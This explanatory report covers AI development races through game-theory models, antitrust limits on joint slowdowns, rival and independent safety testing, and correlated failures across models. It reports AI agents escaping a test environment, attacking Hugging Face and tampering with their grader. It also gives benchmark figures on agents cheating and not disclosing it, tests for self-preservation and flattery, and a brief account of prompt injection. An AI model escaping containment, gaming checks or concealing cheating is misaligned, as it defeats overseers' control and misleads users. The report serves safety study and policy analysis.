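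Rivals might not slow down when one developer does. According to the Harris School, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to if that developer credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, however, a small step back from a level race slows the others only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. For three developers the threshold is 3, which is also the value Gan assumes for Π/B, so a small step has no effect on the others. For four developers the threshold would be 8. If the prize is too small for Π/B to reach the threshold, rivals take advantage of the opening and speed up.

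Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves a high risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. If every developer had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, racing developers would raise their research share to 75 per cent, taking all the computing power they now use to serve customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule on speed applied as well. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the race in the model unchanged.

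### Publishing everything at once

Gan found that the race would also end if every developer immediately published all its findings about capabilities. A discovery by one would then move all of them forward equally, so nobody could get ahead. Research by each of the N developers would contribute 1/N of the shared pace and 1/N of the shared hazard. These fractions cancel, so the hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

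Full, immediate publication is a demanding condition. If developers delay publication, the discoverer has a lead until then. If they keep some research private, they still have a reason to race on that research. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and people who want to misuse AI. Releasing an AI model's weights while keeping the research behind it secret would fall well short of what Gan describes.

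Publication ends the race here because sharing the research closes the capability gap between teams. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes the race worse, but they considered teams learning how capable their rivals are, which leaves the gap in place.

### When developers hide their progress

Knowing about a rival's progress can also help in a race that lasts long enough for developers to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g. The firms can go faster, up to a speed of 1. If the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

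Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms' behaviour depends on how the risk compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. When the risk is below 0.5, the firms can't keep to the safe pace, because either would gain by racing. When it is above 1, they can, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

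Between the cut-offs, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race and also for both to keep to the safe pace. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither can reach that outcome alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. That small difference is enough to keep the firms racing.

Secrecy matters most in this middle range. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only after a six-month lag, when the rival deploys its model. If safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, a firm could break an understanding to hold back and gain the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before anyone noticed. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can survive only if the lag is below some maximum. They suggest that firms could reveal internal progress earlier, for example to an outside evaluator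 such as METR, which tests AI models.

Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also favours fast detection. It assumes that firms can't restart once they stop. If each firm can quickly tell when the other has stopped, it gains little by holding out longer, so neither pushes the frontier as far.

This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' advice that teams with strong enmity should keep their knowledge secret. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other, so information only shows them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and that prospect deters the rival. Developers that release several models a year are probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Armstrong and colleagues' model might fit the end of a race, if a single breakthrough decides the outcome.

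Even with full transparency, racing remains an equilibrium in the middle range, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh also studied only two firms. With five, a single firm secretly accelerating could end the mutual restraint, and each firm would have four rivals to watch.

### A race between 338 people

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people recruited online, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 units more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.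 The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

A player who chose unsafe development risked losing everything, but only if they won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent didn't choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

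The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers added afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it, compared with if the opponent had also played safe. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

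The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When only the player had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns may not be causal.

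The experiment also did not vary the number of rivals, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. Its results lend some support to the idea that one developer's risk-taking spreads to others, but they cannot show whether five developers would be more dangerous than two.

### Is there really a prize for winning?

All these models assume that finishing first brings a large reward. In Gan's model, the risk depends heavily on this assumption. With three developers and a starting probability of 75 per cent, halving κ reduces the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent. The probability would be 12 per cent if finishing early gave no advantage in the contest.

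*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the reward for leading is smaller and more temporary than talk of a race suggests, because AI has no finish line and rivals soon learn what the leader knows. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Customers can also switch easily between AI products, which makes it hard for a leader to keep them.

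The main counter-argument is that AI might soon improve itself, which would make a lead of a few months grow instead of shrink. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader down. The point about diminishing returns is less reassuring now that AI appears to be speeding up development at the leading companies. Even with diminishing returns, self-improvement could produce a lasting lead if the leader used a brief advantage to take control of scarce chips or disable its rivals.

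Developers also act on the prize they expect, whether or not it exists. If Arbel and Tokson are right, racing is a mistake, but executives who believe the race has a finish line will still race. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that it must hurry.

### Foreign rivals and the winner's power

Gan's model covers a domestic industry, and a common rule or merger among domestic developers would not bind developers abroad. If all American developers merged while one Chinese developer kept pace, two developers would still be racing. With two developers, Gan's formula gives a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe, not 6 per cent, and in Polborn's model two is the most dangerous number of developers.

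A foreign rival might not race as hard as the models assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If this is right, the number of racers depends partly on how the leading country behaves.

The models also leave out what the winner does with its power. Armstrong and colleagues come closest to including it, because a team that expects a rival to abuse its victory will feel more enmity and take less care over safety to keep that rival from winning. But they count only disasters caused by unsafe AI, so a winner who becomes a dictator using AI that works perfectly counts as a success in their model.

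This danger could change the case for a single developer. Suppose that a seizure of power would be as bad as a catastrophe, and that it could not happen with three competing developers. In Gan's main scenario, replacing them with a monopolist would reduce the total danger as long as the monopolist's chance of seizing power, if it avoided a catastrophe, was below about 73 per cent. In the scenario that starts from 25 per cent, the limit is about 22 per cent. Three developers under a common rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe by as much without creating a monopoly, provided that something stopped each of them from breaking the rule.

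## Can competing developers slow down or police one another?

Competing developers can find faults in each other's models, and they sometimes copy each other's precautions. Slowing down is harder, because a company that pauses alone delays dangerous AI very little, and companies that agree to pause together may break antitrust law.

### The race to the top

Competition could make AI safer if customers cared enough about safety. Rival companies have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a motive to publicise them. Customers could then choose the safer model, and companies that lost customers would have to improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

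Job applicants can have the same effect as customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, but he gives no figures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in, which could mislead rivals about how much it matters.

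OpenAI has followed Anthropic's lead in at least one clear case. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and that OpenAI soon promised the same. Mowshowitz welcomes both promises but finds that neither company has fully kept its word, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

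Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, which does more harm than good if the precautions are inadequate.

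### Testing a rival's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which checked whether the models flattered users, acted to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine human oversight.

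The exercise found no serious misalignment but found faults in both companies' models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best. The company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

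The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models are good evidence that rivals have the skill to check each other. They are weaker evidence that rivals will keep doing so, because each company needed the other's permission to test without the usual safeguards. Anthropic later withdrew this special access after a dispute over terms of use, as Techzine reported. The tests covered only released models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results. A company can test a rival's public model as an ordinary customer, but it can't access a model that the rival uses only internally.

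### What customers can see

Independent testers don't need a rival's cooperation. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test puts AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, through 25 scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which they cheat instead of doing the work.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These gaps are large enough to matter to a customer, but the company's name is a poor guide to a model's score, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only 8.0 per cent. An average can also hide a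 serious fault, because an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent.

Models rank differently on different dangers, so a customer who wants the safest one has to decide which danger matters most. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI will read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted these attacks best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

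Tests of the same danger can also produce different rankings. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a cheating test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the best result, at 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Any OpenAI model in that index must have scored 39 per cent or more, yet Gray Swan ranks an OpenAI model first. The two organisations may have tested different versions, and their tasks differ.

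Customers may not have to give up performance to get an honest agent. According to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute found no link between how capable models were and how often they cheated, and its researchers suspect that training methods cause the cheating. If so, developers could reduce it by changing how they train models. The institute also found that models did not disclose their cheating, so customers may not notice it unless they have seen an outside test.

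### Whether anyone pays for caution

Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top, but it is too new to show whether customers will switch. Customers have an obvious reason to avoid an agent that cheats, because they are left with the faulty work. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, since most of the harm would fall on other people. They also gain almost nothing when a developer trains its next model more slowly. Competition is therefore more likely to make developers fix faults that hurt their customers than to slow development.

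Investors might reward caution instead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

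### When one company holds back

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is for one company to commit to stopping. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by how dangerous they were. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add safeguards, or weaken the model or delay its release if the safeguards weren't ready.

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be dangerous. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to wait "painful", although the delay lasted only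 a few days.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that critics cited this in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In June, Tech Trenches had criticised an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge protects the company from losing its lead, but it doesn't apply if even one rival refuses to slow down.

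The delay announced on 30 November had no such condition. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety work fell short. He considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 staff from capabilities work to safety and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

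The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when training starts.

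Waiting before using a new model for AI research would slow development more, because the wait recurs with each model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
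|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that developers stick to the wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe a delay took place. Even if Anthropic keeps its word, in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves far less than a common rule.

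OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In July about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for successful results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

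OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed after tightening containment, and now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop while competing with others, at least for a couple of weeks. But a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and lost customers, and companies have less reason to stop for a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

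### Agreeing on a limit

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

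Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for n words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. At one in two, its perplexity would be 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and a developer could train a model that scored below it only by showing that its safeguards were good enough.

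Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A developer that reached the floor could therefore keep improving its model this way, and Kaplan warned that the limit would push companies to do so. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, for example by making a model slightly worse at predicting the agreed test text while improving it everywhere else.

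Any limit on the pace of development would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Developers would need inspectors inside each other's companies, or an outsider they all trusted, to know everyone was keeping the agreement.

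### Why antitrust law stands in the way

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without doing so. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown this way, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

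The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

The legal risk of an agreement depends heavily on its terms. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it does not directly address the race. Existing law only partly protects joint research, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of prosecution may deter even lawful cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing accident reports.

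Within hours of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed versions of its proposal, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). On 18 September, within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and the other three companies, alleging that this public support was an illegal agreement to slow down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

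Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the wider plan would favour established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules.

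Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make joint testing and accident reports less risky while leaving courts free to punish a cartel. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, and it probably couldn't make it safe to sign an outright agreement to slow down.

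Agreements between competitors to slow down draw legal scrutiny for good reason. If five developers agreed to postpone their next models for a year, each could save money on training and keep selling its current models without worrying that the others would release a better one, even if none of them used the year to improve safety. Developers' independence from one another protects customers from this, but it also prevents a company that thinks everyone should slow down from arranging it with its rivals. A law could limit every developer's pace without an agreement between them, but it would make them all less independent of the government.

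## Does a larger number of developers help if their models fail alike?

Having several developers is a useful safeguard only if their models fail in different cases, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, each extra developer usually adds to the danger, however varied the models are.

### Why rival companies build similar models

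Frontier developers take much of their training text from the same public web and use similar neural network designs. Researchers who change employers take their methods with them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Most developers also rely on a few kinds of chip, which favours methods that run well on them. Some developers train their models on a rival's outputs, deliberately or because the web now contains so much AI-written text.

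The component-sharing hypothesis is that shared components cause shared failures. For example, if two banks build their lending software on the same model, they may wrongly reject the same applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the hypothesis to work by Bommasani and colleagues in 2022.

Models can miss the same things even when their answers differ. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared shopping advice from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies' models tended to miss the same lesser-known brands, but they recommended different brands among those they found. A customer who compared the two lists would see different recommendations but could not tell from them which brands both had left out.

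### Two safeguards and five developers

Suppose a company checks every request to its AI with two safeguards, each of which misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests. A dangerous request gets through only if both miss it. If the safeguards fail independently, 1 per cent of dangerous requests get through (0.1 × 0.1).

Correlated failure means that safeguards or models fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, use a formula that shows how much this matters. If each safeguard fails with probability λ, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is

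λ² + ρλ(1 − λ).

A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the safeguards always fail together. At 0.5, both safeguards miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent, of dangerous requests. The second safeguard still cuts the risk by almost half, but an independent one would cut it by nine-tenths.

Suppose each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and any one of them could do so alone. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. With a single developer it would be 1 per cent. It would also be 1 per cent if all five always failed together, but then no developer would have a working system to help with the response.

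Having models that fail in different ways helps when harm occurs only if all of them fail, as when one company's model checks another's. But if one failure is enough, as when a single escaped model could do irreparable damage, having more developers makes harm more likely.

### When everyone uses the same ranking

Relying on one system can do harm even if it is better than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants, choosing in a random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same imperfect list, whereas ranking the applicants itself would give it an independent assessment.

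Suppose two firms are choosing among three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, each firm expects 6.21 if both use their own rankings. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, it expects 6.38 and the other expects 6.14. The other firm then does better by switching too, which leaves each with 6.18, less than when both used their own rankings.

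The loss in this example is only about half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on such losses in a related hiring market, and concludes that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither model includes a catastrophe, so they show that similarity causes losses in normal conditions but not how bad a shared failure could be.

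### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

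Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. Another leading developer may therefore add less variety than a weaker model would.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, suggests that consulting many models adds little. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

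Another way to measure a group's value is by the number of independent members it is equivalent to. If N members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in estimating quantities. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.7.

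*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. An event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so part of the gap between models and humans may come from the choice of questions.

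### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Two models may get the same questions wrong because their errors have a common source, or just because the questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much difficulty matters by reanalysing data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They estimated how difficult each question was, including how tempting each wrong answer was, and measured only the agreement that difficulty could not explain. On the first leaderboard, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

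However, this method can hide real similarity, because a flaw shared by all the models makes the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as other companies' models were added. On the second leaderboard, which had a wider range of contributors, models formed groups that seemed to match their origins better than their skills. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the similarity on that leaderboard was real, but they could not determine whether the same was true of the first.

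Correlated failures are dangerous whatever causes them. Suppose that a fifth of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and that two safeguards with no shared flaw each miss half of these and none of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10 per cent of all dangerous requests, and 5 per cent get past both. If every request were equally hard and each safeguard still missed 10 per cent, only 1 per cent would get past both. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A differently trained safeguard could correct a shared flaw, but if the requests are hard for every kind of model, the company needs a safeguard that is better at recognising them.

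### AI judges prefer models like themselves

Developers increasingly use one model to grade or supervise another, and similarity weakens this kind of oversight. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 per cent by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent, their similarity score is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option.

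Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67 per cent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

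Part of the reason is that a judge model that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model and reject the correct one. As Kim and colleagues found, judges therefore underrate models that are more accurate than they are. This is a serious weakness if developers hope to use today's models to supervise stronger ones.

Differences between models can also help in training. In experiments with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker one's answers, and the stronger model improved more when the two were less alike. But they found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as capabilities grew. Goel's and Kim's teams used exam questions and job applications in their tests, so their results don't show how often two models would miss the same attempt at deception or sabotage.

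### Similar ideas

Models may also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers usually scored 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data and training on AI-written text as possible causes, but could not test this because companies keep their training methods secret.

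That comparison exaggerates the effect, because random pairs mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remained unexplained. Neither team collected human answers for comparison.

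Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless found that when they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. But *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models were much worse than people at giving different answers from one another in a game that rewarded it. A developer that asks several companies' models how its system might fail could therefore get much the same list from each.

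### Why similar technology can hasten release

Similarity can also affect when companies release their products. Choi and colleagues modelled two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. Either product may be unsafe. A firm that releases early finds out whether its product is safe, and gets a larger share of the market if the other firm enters later.

Suppose that each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe and that testing always reveals whether it is. A safe product with the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods. An unsafe product with the whole market loses 1 in the first period and then leaves the market. A firm that releases early on its own can therefore expect to lose 0.10 in the first period, or 0.05 if both firms release early and share the market. If both products are safe, a firm that releases first keeps 73 per cent of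 the market in the second period instead of 50. Its expected gain from going first is therefore 0.23 times the chance that both products are safe.

| Correlation between the products' risks | Chance that both are safe (%) | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.047 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 33 | 0.075 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 1 | 45 | 0.104 | Both release early |

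When the gain is below 0.05, waiting is better whatever the rival does, and when it is above 0.10, early release is better. Between these values, each firm releases early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Waiting would give the firms higher joint profits in all three cases.

Similar technologies make early release more attractive because a firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe. The first mover's larger share matters only when there is a rival to share the market with. If the technologies are very different, a firm that waits may have the market to itself because its rival's product has failed.

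Similarity can have the opposite effect if testing is poor. When two products have the same risks, each firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Both may then hold back even when releasing early would raise their joint profits. Choi and colleagues call this a distortion, but they find that if the possible harm to society is large and both periods in their model matter about equally, everyone is best off when neither firm releases early, so the hesitation could protect the public.

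The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. A developer could not do this with a system that had escaped its control, so the model is better suited to failures that companies can fix.

Choi and colleagues recommend making firms liable for more of the harm they cause, and reducing both the advantage of going first and the similarity between technologies. Their suggestions include public support for open-weight models and more computing power for academic researchers. Open weights could reduce the advantage of going first, but they could also make products more alike, as Bostrom warned open publication could. Where such measures aren't enough, Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

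### When it helps for models to be alike

Some similarity comes from companies adopting the same good ideas. If one developer finds a better way to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons, everyone is safer if the others copy it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. An algorithm used everywhere may be the best one available.

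A shared improvement can make joint failures rarer even if it makes the safeguards' failures more correlated. Suppose the two safeguards from the earlier example adopt a common method that cuts each one's miss rate from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. The share of dangerous requests that both miss falls from 5.5 to 3.2 per cent. If their failures had originally been independent, however, the common method would have raised that share from 1 to 3.2 per cent.

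The case for sharing a safety method is stronger where one developer's failure is enough to cause a disaster. If a shared method halved each of the five developers' chances of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 4.9 per cent to no more than 2.5 per cent, however correlated the remaining failures were. The main danger is that an attacker who learned to defeat the method could use the same attack against every developer.

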